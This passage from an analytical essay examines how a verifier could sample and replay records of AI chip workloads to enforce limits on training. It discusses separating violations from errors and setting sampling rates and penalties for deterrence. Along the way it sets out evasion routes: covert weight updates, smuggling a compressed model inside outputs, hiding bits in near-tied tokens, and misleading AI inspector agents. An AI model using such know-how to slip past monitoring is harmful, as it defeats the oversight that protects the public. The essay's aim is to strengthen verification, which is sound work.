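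Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally fits within such limits and that frontier training can't, even with algorithms designed to get around them. One of them gives an example in which the prover first commits to a fixed set of weights and inference code. An honest answer can then be reproduced from the weights, the code and a small input, about 2 megabytes for a million tokens of text. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on a million times as much input.

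Dividing the training of a model like Kimi K3 into steps of a million tokens each wouldn't keep the prover within the 2-megabyte limit. Every step starts from the weights and optimiser averages that the previous step produced. These aren't in the fixed set, so the prover would have to supply them as input, and they would be 5 to 10 million times the limit.

This reasoning is persuasive for ordinary training spread over many groups of chips, which must constantly exchange updates through the taps. A trillion-token run would involve a million such updates. If the verifier replayed one record in 1,000, the chance of missing every update would be effectively zero. Even if it replayed only one in a million, the chance would be 37%.

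Training inside a single group is harder to rule out. About 300 H100s at full speed could do nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, exchanging their updates over the untapped network inside the group. While training, the same chips could answer some customers honestly, and those answers would pass every replay. The prover would still have to get the finished model out by disguising pieces of it as answers. Regular memory wipes would prevent the training if they were fast enough.

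The verifier's chance of noticing depends on the sampling rate. A model with 280 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Researchers have compressed models by a further factor of 16 with little loss of quality. That would shrink this one to 17.5 gigabytes, or 8,750 outputs of 2 megabytes each. If the verifier checks one output in 1,000, all 8,750 go unchecked about once in 6,000 attempts. If it checks one in 1.6 million, as in Cankaya's example, they all go unchecked more than 99% of the time.

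A verifier can work backwards from the smallest leak that matters:

sampling rate ≈ 3 × (largest permitted output) ÷ (smallest total worth smuggling)

If outputs can be up to 2 megabytes, a 95% chance of catching the 17.5-gigabyte model requires checking about one output in 2,900. If outputs are limited to 2 kilobytes, or about 1,000 tokens, checking one in 2.9 million is enough. Limiting output size can therefore reduce the work of checking far more than a more efficient proof method would.

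Other proposals limit network traffic instead of using replay. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes small groups of chips whose outside connections are fast enough for inference but too slow for frontier training. The design also sends each request to a random group, which makes it harder to divide a training run among groups. At 10 megabytes a second for each rack, an update to a trillion weights would take more than a day to send. But developers have trained smaller models with compressed updates that they exchange only occasionally. The July assessment estimates that the limit might slow training only tenfold with those techniques, though it extrapolates from a run with 20 copies of a 72-billion-weight model.

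Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for all of these methods. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this process is inference and needs little communication, and concludes that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective. A developer could generate attempts with the verified 95% of its computing power and covertly adjust the weights with the other 5%.

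Every record from the monitored chips would then be genuine, and each would fit within the limits on inputs, outputs and computing. The claim by Reuter and colleagues would still be true as worded, since the monitored data centre isn't carrying out the whole training run, but the prover would get its model anyway. The verifier has its best chance to interfere when the prover loads the adjusted weights back onto the monitored chips for the next round. If every new set of weights needs approval, the prover can't update the model often without attracting attention. It might instead disguise small corrections to the weights as prompts. That would be easier if the data centre also served models that take in video, because the limit on inputs would have to be much higher.

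## Telling a violation from an error after a failed check

One failed check is enough to establish a violation only if honest provers never fail one. If they sometimes do, a cheater who fails a check can blame a broken machine. The calculations so far have counted every failed check as a violation, and Cankaya does the same when he argues that random sampling has to catch a covert adversary only once.

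When a replay doesn't match the record, the verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheater has less to fear from a failed check if the verifier usually blames malfunction, but treating every bug as a breach will lead to false accusations that soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

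### Innocent causes

Hardware faults are probably the smallest part of the problem. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and change a result, but Baker and colleagues cite one study that found at most about one such error per billion hours of a device's operation, and another that found at most about 30. Even at the higher rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips would have about one error a week, counting each chip as one device. A sample of one request in 1.6 million would almost never include that error. A chip with a lasting defect is a bigger problem because it can cause errors in many records.

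Rounding differences are much more common. In inference, the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. In the paper's own experiments, over 98% of tokens matched. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size rarely changes a token, and that when it does, the model's two best candidates are usually nearly tied. But a changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. A verifier should therefore feed the recorded answer through the model and check each token in its place, instead of generating a fresh answer.

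Software errors can affect many records at once. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A prover with a bug like that could fail repeated checks without breaking any rule. A company that forgot to log a software update could too. When Cankaya compared two versions of Nvidia's software, the model's intermediate results differed by 1% to 5%.

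A check can also fail because the verifier's assumptions are wrong. In resource accounting, the verifier may deliberately assume that the prover uses its chips very efficiently, so that a skilled prover can't hide spare capacity. An honest but less efficient prover then can't account for all the computing it supposedly did. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that is achievable in practice and helping the prover reach it.

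Finally, some rules concern what a computation is for, such as a ban on covert influence campaigns. Cankaya would let AI models, called "inspector agents", read the sampled records and judge them. These agents will misjudge some records, and a prover might plant text in a record to mislead them. He says the agents need a low false-alarm rate but doesn't specify one.

### Eleven thousand checks a day

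Suppose the verifier makes 11,000 checks a day, as in Cankaya's example, and the prover breaks the rules in 0.028% of its requests. On average, the checks will find about three violations a day. How easily the verifier can tell these from errors depends on how often honest records fail the check.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of failures that are violations | Days of counting needed |
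|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 97% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 74% | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 22% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 3% | 185 |

The last column shows roughly how long the verifier must count failures to have a 95% chance of noticing the excess, with a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest prover.

Three extra failures a day are easy to notice when the verifier expects one false alarm a day, but hard to notice when it expects 11, because an honest prover would then have 14 or more failures on about one day in five. The verifier could detect the extra failures by counting for three weeks, but only if it knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If that rate could be anywhere from 1 to 1.3 per 1,000 checks, no amount of counting would show whether the extra failures were violations. A routine software update might shift the rate by that much.

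### Repeating the check and setting a tolerance

The easiest response to a failed check is to repeat it. If the replay machine malfunctioned, the second check will probably pass, whereas a false record would fail every time. If malfunctions are independent and occur once in 1,000 checks, then at 11,000 checks a day, a check and its repeat would both malfunction about once every three months.

Repeating a check removes only the errors made during the check itself. If the prover's chip made a mistake in the original computation, or the log gives the wrong software version, the record will fail again. If one false alarm in ten had a lasting cause like this, about one a day would remain no matter how many times the check was repeated.

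Requiring repeat inspections to agree can also let violations through. If an automated inspector detects a violation 80% of the time, and the verifier acts only when two independent inspections agree, the verifier will catch 64% of violations. Requiring three to agree would reduce that to 51%.

A tolerance involves a similar trade-off. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the prover and verifier use the same random seed to choose among likely tokens, so they should nearly always choose the same ones. The verifier runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and scores each token. A token that matches the copy's choice scores zero, and any other token scores higher the further the copy rates it below that choice. The verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold it set by scoring honest runs.

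Within 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Smaller deviations were harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of chip, because honest scores then varied more. For one model, a slight increase in the randomness of its answers was hard to tell from this ordinary variation. Karvonen and colleagues report some of their results at a threshold that flags 1% of honest batches, which would mean 110 false alarms in 11,000 checks of honest batches.

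To see the drawback of a stricter threshold, suppose honest scores follow a bell curve and a violation raises a batch's score by three standard deviations.

| Honest batches flagged | Violations missed, one batch at a time | Violations missed, averaging four violating batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 1.1% |

Averaging helps because the random noise partly cancels out while the effect of the violation remains. But if only one of the four batches contained a violation, averaging at the strictest threshold would miss it about 99% of the time. Pooling scores therefore works well against a company that serves everyone a cheaper model than it advertises, but poorly against a prover that breaks the rules in 0.028% of its requests.

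*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. Better predictions leave less room to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. A single odd token would then count as a small amount of unexplained information, which is more sensible than treating it as a violation.

But small allowances add up across a large fleet. Suppose a prover hid one bit in every fiftieth token by leaving the token alone or swapping it for a near-tied alternative. About one token in 100 would change, which might pass for rounding noise. At 17 billion requests a day and 500 tokens per request, the hidden bits would total 21 gigabytes a day, more than the 17.5-gigabyte compressed model in the earlier smuggling example.

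### Replaying inference bit for bit

Cankaya would make replays exact, so that no tolerance is needed. In experiments published in June 2026, he ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on rented Nvidia chips. He used unmodified versions of two common inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, and left their settings for repeatable arithmetic off. Repeated runs generally matched to the last bit when he kept the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips the same. Different chips of the same type also matched, as did H100s and H200s, but chips with different core designs gave different results.

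Most of the apparent randomness has a cause that the prover can log, such as the batch size. Cankaya found true randomness only in some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, where the software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. For one of these models, switching to another routine removed the randomness.

He also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need identical chips. It exactly reproduced tens of millions of intermediate results from parts of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The only part it didn't yet imitate was a proprietary routine that H100s sometimes use for short inputs. Scaling up his cost estimate suggests that replaying 11,000 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take at least 100 server processors. That seems affordable, but the program is a proof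 of concept, and he hasn't yet extended it to mixture-of-experts models, the design most frontier models use.

Exact replay can also catch violations that approximate replay misses. When Cankaya compared results from an A100 and an H100, changing the compression format produced differences more than 20 times as large as changing the chip did, but changing the batch size didn't stand out. A prover could therefore add unreported requests to a batch and still pass an approximate check, whereas an exact replay at the declared batch size would usually produce different bits.

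Provers can also make their outputs independent of batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang, have adopted deterministic inference. *MarginGate* gets the same outputs every time by rechecking only the near-ties, which made up 15% to 19% of the steps for two models. Such methods would prevent many false alarms, but Cankaya points out that if batch size no longer affects the output, a verifier can't tell from the output alone whether a prover misreported it.

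He didn't test training. Training adds a backward pass and the merging of results from many chips, and the software for both may add numbers in the order they arrive. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer them. The repeatable run on eight H100s described earlier is also encouraging. It is unclear whether a run on tens of thousands of chips could be exactly repeatable without slowing down too much.

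### The dispute about noise

When Cankaya posted his system overview on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that exact replay would mean freezing or constantly retesting the whole software stack, because a single unpredictable component or update could make replay fail. Cankaya replied that inference normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reasons to want them. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

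The same commenter then objected that inspector agents would raise false alarms so steadily that the verifier would learn to ignore them. A cheater could then keep its violations within the usual level of noise, without needing to evade the sample. Another commenter shared this worry and contrasted inspector agents with a hard compute limit or a list of approved models.

I think exact replay largely answers the objection for a rule that only approved models may run, because it leaves little noise that a cheater could use to disguise a violation. It doesn't help with rules about purpose, because a conversation that is part of an influence campaign will replay as perfectly as any other.

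The first commenter also claimed that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can attribute. That seems too strong, because investigators can use evidence that the detector didn't have. If an inspector agent wrongly flagged one conversation in 100, people could still read all 110 of the day's false alarms. It's less clear whether the prover would let them read so many customers' conversations.

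Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms, and agreeing in advance on a procedure for attributing each failure to error or malice. He does not specify the steps, and asks readers for ideas from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For training, he would rely on audits of finished models until better methods are ready. The commenter thinks the evidence would be most ambiguous there.

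He also proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which they would arouse suspicion. This would partly protect the prover, since the verifier's equipment could be designed to fail and leak one bit of secret information each time. Eleven such faults a day would leak about 4,000 bits a year, enough for 15 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

A generous budget would help a cheater. If honest faults averaged 11 a day and the budget were 20, a prover could have nine violations detected each day, corresponding to about 14 million forbidden requests, and still stay within the budget. The budget should therefore be close to the average number of honest faults, and failures within it should still be open to investigation.

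### An escalation procedure

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, from requesting clarification to imposing partial penalties. Combining these responses with Cankaya's replay checks suggests the following sequence.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on other machines | Whether the checking equipment was at fault | Why the record is wrong |
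| Draw more items | How common the failures are and what they have in common | Whether a pattern reflects a bug or a disguise |
| Disclose more | What the computation did and how the log came to be wrong | Whether the prover has hidden anything outside the records |
| Inspect on site | Whether hardware is defective or someone has tampered with it | Who ordered any tampering, and why |
| Refer to a political body | What the parties will do about the remaining doubt | The facts, unless the earlier steps settled them |

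When the verifier repeats a check, the prover may want to correct its log, for instance by naming a different software version. If the replay then matches bit for bit, the recorded output is almost certainly genuine. A correction can also be incriminating, because if the output matches only at a larger batch size, the server was processing requests that the prover hadn't reported. If the verifier accepts any match within a tolerance, it should limit the number of corrections, because a prover that can try many settings may find one that lets a false record pass.

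The extra items should come from the same chips, hours and software version as the failure. A defective chip will produce failures only in its own work, while a software bug will produce them wherever that version ran. If a tenth of the records in the suspect group were false, 30 more draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one. The prover can't alter these records because it has already committed to them. Baker and colleagues add that the cost of a focused investigation gives provers a reason to be careful. They compare such an investigation to the International Atomic Energy Agency's slow and expensive practice of redoing a nuclear facility's inventory after some ambiguous findings.

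If the failures continue, the tests could reveal more than whether the check passed. People could then examine the prover's declarations directly. The prover's own employees would do this first, and if necessary the verifier would eventually read the prover's code. On site, inspectors could run a suspect chip to see whether it repeats the error, and check the taps and cables. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but at a high economic cost.

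A refusal is usually presumed to indicate a violation. This presumption is strongest for the early steps, because a prover that has kept its records gives up very little by submitting a few more to a sealed auditing room. Refusing to show a rival the code, or to let its inspectors into a military data centre, is more ambiguous because an honest state also has secrets to protect. The agreement should therefore specify which steps each failed check triggers and how long the prover has to comply, so that a refusal is a breach whatever the motive.

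Either side could take unclear cases to a standing commission of technical experts. Baker and colleagues note that arms-control studies have found such commissions useful. If doubt remains, governments have to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability, so that a prover can't commit a major violation through a series of ambiguous ones. If 30 unexplained failures each had an independent 10% chance of being deliberate, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. But if a single undiscovered bug could explain all 30, they might be only slightly stronger evidence of a violation than one failure.

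## Setting the rate from the cheater's gain and penalty

Most of the calculations so far started from a preset detection probability, such as Shavit's 90%. If checks are meant to deter cheating, the verifier should derive that probability from what the prover stands to gain and lose by cheating.

Let the gain G be how much more a successful violation is worth to the prover than obeying the rule. Let the penalty L be everything the prover loses through detection and punishment, not counting any loss of the gain itself. As before, p is the detection probability. For now, suppose detection always leads to punishment.

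### Whether a caught cheater keeps the gain

If detection takes away the gain, a cheater gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Cheating loses on average when (1 − p) × G is less than p × L, which is the same as

p > G/(G + L)

If the cheater keeps the gain even after detection, it gets G in every case and loses L with probability p. Cheating then loses on average only when

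p > G/L

If a verifier can't take away a caught cheater's gain G, even checking everything won't deter cheating once G reaches the penalty L, because the detection probability would have to exceed 1. If the verifier can take the gain away, it needs a detection probability just over 50% when G equals L.

Both formulas assume that the prover decides once and cares only about the average result. A cautious company might stay honest at a lower p, and a government that expects to lose a race anyway might cheat even at a higher one. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, uses the forfeiture formula and states both assumptions explicitly.

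The two cases are easy to mix up. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service in which an operator runs AI models for customers and loses a deposit if a recomputation gives a different answer. The paper's text uses the forfeiture condition, but the caption of its payoff diagram uses G/L. If the deposit were twice the gain, the required chance of a challenge would be 33% under the text's condition and 50% under the caption's. The text's condition seems closer to how the service works, because a successful challenge replaces the false answer. But the service is partly for trading software, and an operator who profited from a trade based on the false answer might keep that profit.

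Which formula applies can depend on when inspectors find the run. In Shavit's example of a year-long forbidden run, inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the prover by the end and about a 68% chance by halfway. Suppose the prover loses the model if inspectors find the run in the first half, but after that has a usable copy hidden elsewhere. The prover then keeps the gain about 32% of the time and pays the penalty 90% of the time, so the penalty L has to exceed about 0.35 times the gain G. That is about three times the penalty required if every detection came early enough to take the model away.

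*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem for two rival countries that pause AI development. Detecting a secret restart helps only if the other country still has time to respond. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that restarts later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative example, the trailing country would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. An inspection schedule that gives enough warning at first could therefore give too little later.

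### The penalties that published targets imply

The formulas also give the smallest penalty that deters cheating at a given p. If a caught cheater forfeits the gain, L must exceed G × (1 − p)/p. If the cheater keeps the gain, L must exceed G/p, which is G more.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the cheater forfeits the gain | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
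| 5% | 19 G | 20 G |
| 10% | 9 G | 10 G |
| 50% | G | 2 G |
| 65% | 0.54 G | 1.54 G |
| 90% | 0.11 G | 1.11 G |
| 95% | 0.05 G | 1.05 G |
| 99% | 0.01 G | 1.01 G |

At Shavit's target of a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of one ninth of the cheater's gain (G) is enough to deter cheating if the verifier can take the model away. If it can't, the penalty must be about 1.11 G. Raising the target to 95% roughly halves the penalty needed in the first case but only lowers it to about 1.05 G in the second, so a verifier that can't take the model away benefits little from the extra sampling.

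If a prover that is caught forfeits the result, the cost of the violation counts towards the penalty, because the prover has spent that money for nothing. If a forbidden run costs $100 million and the verifier has a 90% chance of stopping it and seizing the result, the wasted money alone deters a prover that expects a net gain of less than $900 million. Shavit allows for a prover that would pay double the cost of a run to avoid detection, and such a prover would have more to lose. If the prover keeps the model, the money it spent is no longer a penalty, because it got something it wanted.

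Deterrence can also work when most attempts would succeed. In Gan's example, about a 32% chance of detecting a secret restart in time is enough to deter it. But a country that tried anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed about 68% of the time. Anyone who thinks a single success would be catastrophic has reason to want a much higher p than the formula requires, in case they have misjudged the prover.

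The p in these formulas is the chance of catching a whole attempt, including any retries the verifier doesn't know about. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) considers a data holder that secretly registers several commitments to the same data, perhaps reordered, and gets a different random sample for each. The data holder then shows the auditor only the commitment with the cleanest sample. If a single try would be caught with probability q, a cheater with r tries is caught only when all of them turn out badly, which has probability qʳ.

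If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. The penalty needed with forfeiture then rises from 0.53 G to about 7.4 G, although the sampling rate hasn't changed.

Karamuk and colleagues' remedy is to agree on a name for each audit in advance and have several independent servers accept only one commitment under that name. Random numbers from a public source then determine the sample. The auditor also asks the servers directly what they hold, so the data holder can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a broken server. The scheme requires at least one server to be honest.

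### From the penalty to the number of checks

Suppose that any violation worth worrying about would make a known small fraction x of the items revealing. After n random checks, the chance of escape is about e^(−nx), where e is 2.718. With forfeiture, this has to be less than L/(G + L), so the verifier needs

n ≈ ln(1 + G/L)/x

If the cheater keeps the gain, the chance of escape has to be less than 1 − G/L, and the verifier needs

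n ≈ −ln(1 − G/L)/x

| G/L | Checks needed if the cheater forfeits the gain | Checks needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095/x | 0.11/x |
| 0.5 | 0.41/x | 0.69/x |
| 0.9 | 0.64/x | 2.3/x |
| 0.99 | 0.69/x | 4.6/x |
| 1 | 0.69/x | No number is enough |
| 10 | 2.4/x | No number is enough |
| 100 | 4.6/x | No number is enough |

If a caught cheater forfeits the gain, the number of inspections needed grows slowly as the gain rises above the penalty. Shavit's 771 inspections a year for a run like Chinchilla-280B correspond to a gain nine times the penalty. The verifier would need about 232 if the gain equalled the penalty and about 1,545 if it were 100 times the penalty. So a verifier that puts the ratio of gain to penalty at 10 when it is really 100 needs less than twice as many inspections as it planned.

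This is a good reason to do the calculation even though nobody knows the gain precisely, but it doesn't apply to a cheater who keeps the gain. As G approaches L, the number of checks needed grows without limit. A verifier that estimates G/L at 0.9 will plan for 2.3/x checks, but if the ratio is really 1.1, no number of checks is enough.

### A cheater who chooses the scale

The slow growth also depends on x being fixed, but a cheater that can choose the scale of its violation will look for the scale that benefits it most.

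Suppose the gain is proportional to the scale. Let g be what it would be worth to violate the rule in every item, so that a violation in a fraction x of them is worth g × x, and suppose the cheater forfeits all of this on detection. Cheating is unprofitable when

g × x < L × (e^(nx) − 1)

For very small x, the right-hand side is almost exactly L × n × x, so n has to be at least g/L. For larger x, the right-hand side grows faster than the gain. The smallest violations are therefore the hardest to deter, so g/L checks are enough to deter violations of any size.

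If g is 1,000 times L, a verifier that expects a violation on 1% of the items would put G/L at 10 and make about 240 checks. This deters a 1% violation, but the cheater can still make an average profit of about 0.95 L by choosing the most profitable scale, about 0.32% of the items. With 1,000 checks, no scale is profitable. If g were 10,000 times L, the verifier would need 10,000 checks, so when the cheater can choose the scale, a tenfold error in the ratio means a tenfold error in the number of checks.

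*ReplayAudit*'s figures fit this pattern. In its example, a spot check samples 10 of 200 records, and the penalty must exceed 19, 3.38 or 1.45 times the gain when one, five or ten records are false. If every false record is worth the same amount, these thresholds equal 19, 16.9 and 14.5 times the value of one record, so a penalty large enough to deter a single false record also deters the larger violations.

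Dividing both sides of the rule by the number of items gives a simple version of it:

sampling rate > gain per item ÷ L

Halving what a cheater can gain from one record therefore halves the sampling rate needed, which is another reason to limit the size of each record. At the sampling rate in Cankaya's example, one request in 1.6 million, the penalty would have to be 1.6 million times the value of one forbidden request. If a request is worth a dollar, the penalty is $1.6 million, which seems easy to impose on a large company. It rises to $1.6 billion if each request carries out hours of computing worth $1,000.

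That assumes the cheater forfeits all its gains, including those from unchecked requests, which is doubtful for an influence campaign that has already run. If the cheater keeps the gain, the result depends almost entirely on whether L is larger than g. If L is larger, one check is enough to deter cheating, because it detects the violation with probability x, making the expected penalty x × L, which exceeds the gain of x × g. Otherwise, no number of checks deters a violation covering more than L/g of the items.

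The gain from cheating is rarely proportional to its scale. Half of the forbidden training may produce a model that is useless to the prover. The verifier can then use the smallest violation worth committing as x in the earlier formulas. In other cases, the first small violation is worth the most. If the gain grew with the square root of x, no number of checks would deter every violation. With a gain of 10 L × √x and 1,000 checks, the prover would still gain on balance by cheating on fewer than about 0.01% of the items. The verifier would have to decide whether violations that small matter.

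The gain also depends on the method of cheating. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for checking a model's answers one layer at a time, notes that falsifying a single boundary between layers saves little computing, while replacing a long stretch of the model saves more but leaves more places where a check would fail. It warns that a cleverly constructed set of different weights might pass every check with less computing, and that a realistic estimate of the gain would require testing complete attacks. Like Zhao and colleagues' scheme, *SEDULity* (2025) pays provers for training models and lets them choose what share of the job to do honestly. That seems the right way to model a company trying to save money, and it doesn't assume that cheaters always cheat on a scale that is convenient for the verifier.

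### From detection to punishment

In all these calculations, detection automatically leads to punishment. In practice, punishment requires at least five steps. The violation has to lie within the sampling frame, the sample has to include a revealing item, and the inspector has to recognise it. Investigators then have to attribute it to deliberate cheating rather than an error, and somebody has to impose the penalty. The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

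The values in this table are made up.

| Step | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that everything so far succeeds | Penalty needed with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample includes a revealing item | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 G |
| The violation is in the frame | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.23 G |
| The inspector recognises it | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.30 G |
| Investigators attribute it to cheating | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.86 G |
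| Somebody imposes the penalty | 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.7 G |

Together, these values raise the penalty needed from 0.11 G to 2.7 G, though none looks disastrous on its own. If a caught cheater keeps the gain, the penalty needed rises from 1.11 G to 3.7 G.

Additional sampling does little to repair this. Doubling the number of checks would raise the first value from 0.9 to 0.99, which reduces the penalty needed from 2.7 G to 2.4 G. Raising the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce it to 1.3 G. With the other values unchanged, even checking every item would leave the chance of punishment at 30%, so no sampling rate could deter a prover whose gain was more than 43% of the penalty. (Recognition is a partial exception, because if inspectors miss revealing items at random, more checks give them more chances.)

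A prover can sometimes lose the gain from cheating without being punished. Suppose the verifier can shut down the forbidden project as soon as investigators attribute it, even if governments can't agree on a penalty. The prover then loses the gain 54% of the time and is penalized 27% of the time, so the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 2.7 G to 1.7 G. An agreement that lets inspectors halt a project therefore provides some deterrence that doesn't depend on a political decision to punish.

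*Seal, Then Sample* uses a shorter chain, with separate symbols for the gain from cheating, the chance of an audit, the chance that an audit detects the cheating, and the enforceable penalty. Baker and colleagues list attribution and enforcement among the wider challenges for international verification. They think both may be manageable but don't assign a probability to either. I haven't found a proposal for verifying AI training that estimates the whole chain.

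Punishing innocent provers weakens deterrence too, because a prover that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey. If an honest prover is punished with probability f, the penalty needed with forfeiture becomes G × (1 − p)/(p − f). With p at 0.27 and f at 0.05, it rises from 2.7 G to 3.3 G. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, includes this effect. It can set a payment and deposit that make cheating unprofitable only if its chance of detecting cheating exceeds its rate of false rejections. A verifier that lowers the standard of proof to make attribution easier therefore has to monitor any rise in f.

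Better evidence can improve attribution without that drawback. In Aumann and Lindell's original scheme, a party that detects cheating can't prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters*, by the cryptographers Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi, adds a certificate that the honest party can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's private data, and a dishonest party can't forge one to frame someone. Asharov and Orlandi believe fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient.

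A verifier could publish something similar for AI training, such as the prover's signed hash with proof that the record behind it fails to replay. This would help persuade allies or a court that the failure was real, but it wouldn't show that the failure was deliberate. A government might also care less about exposure than a company would.

### Fines and deposits

For companies, the law may set L. Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to hand over documents or to give the Commission access to a model can lead to the same fine.

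The Act allows large training runs but imposes extra duties on models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion understated its training compute to avoid those duties, it could be fined up to €600 million.

| What the provider gains | Expected fine | p needed if it forfeits the gain | p needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 million in safety testing and paperwork | €600 million | 9% | 10% |
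| €60 million in safety testing and paperwork | €60 million | 50% | No p is enough |
| €900 million from an earlier launch | €600 million | 60% | No p is enough |

The fine easily deters a provider that only wants to save on compliance, as long as the Commission would impose something near the maximum. A provider that expects to pay a tenth of that is much harder to deter. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This would take away some of the gain from an early launch, but the provider would keep the experience, customers and data it had already acquired.

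A turnover-based fine depends on the size of the company rather than the size of the violation. It deters a large firm from a small violation, but not a start-up with little revenue and a very valuable model. A company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined at most €15 million, far less than a frontier training run costs.

Commercial sampling schemes often avoid these doubts by taking a deposit in advance. Both sides then know L, and nobody has to find the cheater's assets or persuade a court. *SEDULity* sets the penalty as a multiple of the payment for the job and takes it from the deposit, in addition to withholding the payment. *OVIG* notes that the penalty can't be larger than the deposit, so a low sampling rate requires a large deposit. At a 5% detection probability, a prover that could gain €1,000 by cheating would have to deposit more than €19,000. The cost of tying up that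 money might exceed the cost of checking more often.

A deposit deters cheating only if a cheater who is caught loses it. Alves and colleagues' service has two kinds of check, and failing the less demanding one, a "light audit", can't by itself lead to the loss of the deposit. They still count light audits towards the probability of a challenge, which is reasonable only to the extent that somebody follows up a failed audit with a full challenge. If light audits cover 10% of the jobs and somebody follows up half of the failures, they add 5 percentage points to that probability rather than 10.

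*TAO* (2025), another deposit scheme, combines random audits with challenges from anyone who chooses to recheck a result. Its detection probability is roughly the sum of the two rates, so 4% random audits and 6% voluntary challenges would give about 10%. The scheme controls only the random audits, though, and volunteers may lose interest if they rarely find anything.

*TAO* also distinguishes an operator that saves money by running a smaller model from one that deliberately manipulates the result. It argues that effective manipulation is unprofitable because it costs far more than the operator's fee. As with Zhao and colleagues' scheme, this argument fails if the operator has an outside interest in a false result. *OVIG* accounts for that interest with a separate term for the private value of a successful deviation.

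The next table lists what each work states about the three quantities.

| Work | Detection probability | Gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 90% | Not stated | Civil and criminal penalties for companies, with no amounts |
| Cankaya | No target | Appears in an inequality, with no value | Appears in the same inequality, with no value |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | 65% in one example | Not stated | Permanent loss of trust, with no value |
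| Gan | About 32%, in time to respond | Assumed national payoffs | The other country restarts development, with assumed payoffs |
| Karamuk and colleagues | 5% or 10% in examples | A symbol | 19 or 9 times the gain |
| *ReplayAudit* | 5%, 23% or 41% in examples | A symbol | 19, 3.38 or 1.45 times the gain |
| Alves and colleagues | "Any reasonable challenge probability" | A symbol | The operator's deposit |
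| *OVIG* | Above the rate of false rejections | Computing cost saved, plus any private value | Up to the deposit |
| *SEDULity* | Depends on the share of training faked | Computing cost saved | The lost payment, plus a multiple of it from the deposit |

In the commercial schemes, a contract sets the penalty, and a lazy prover's gain can be estimated from the price of computing. The private value in *OVIG*, which is what a successful deviation is worth to the prover, is harder to estimate because it doesn't appear in a contract. For a government training a forbidden model, that private value would be nearly all of G.

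## Whether gain and penalty can be estimated

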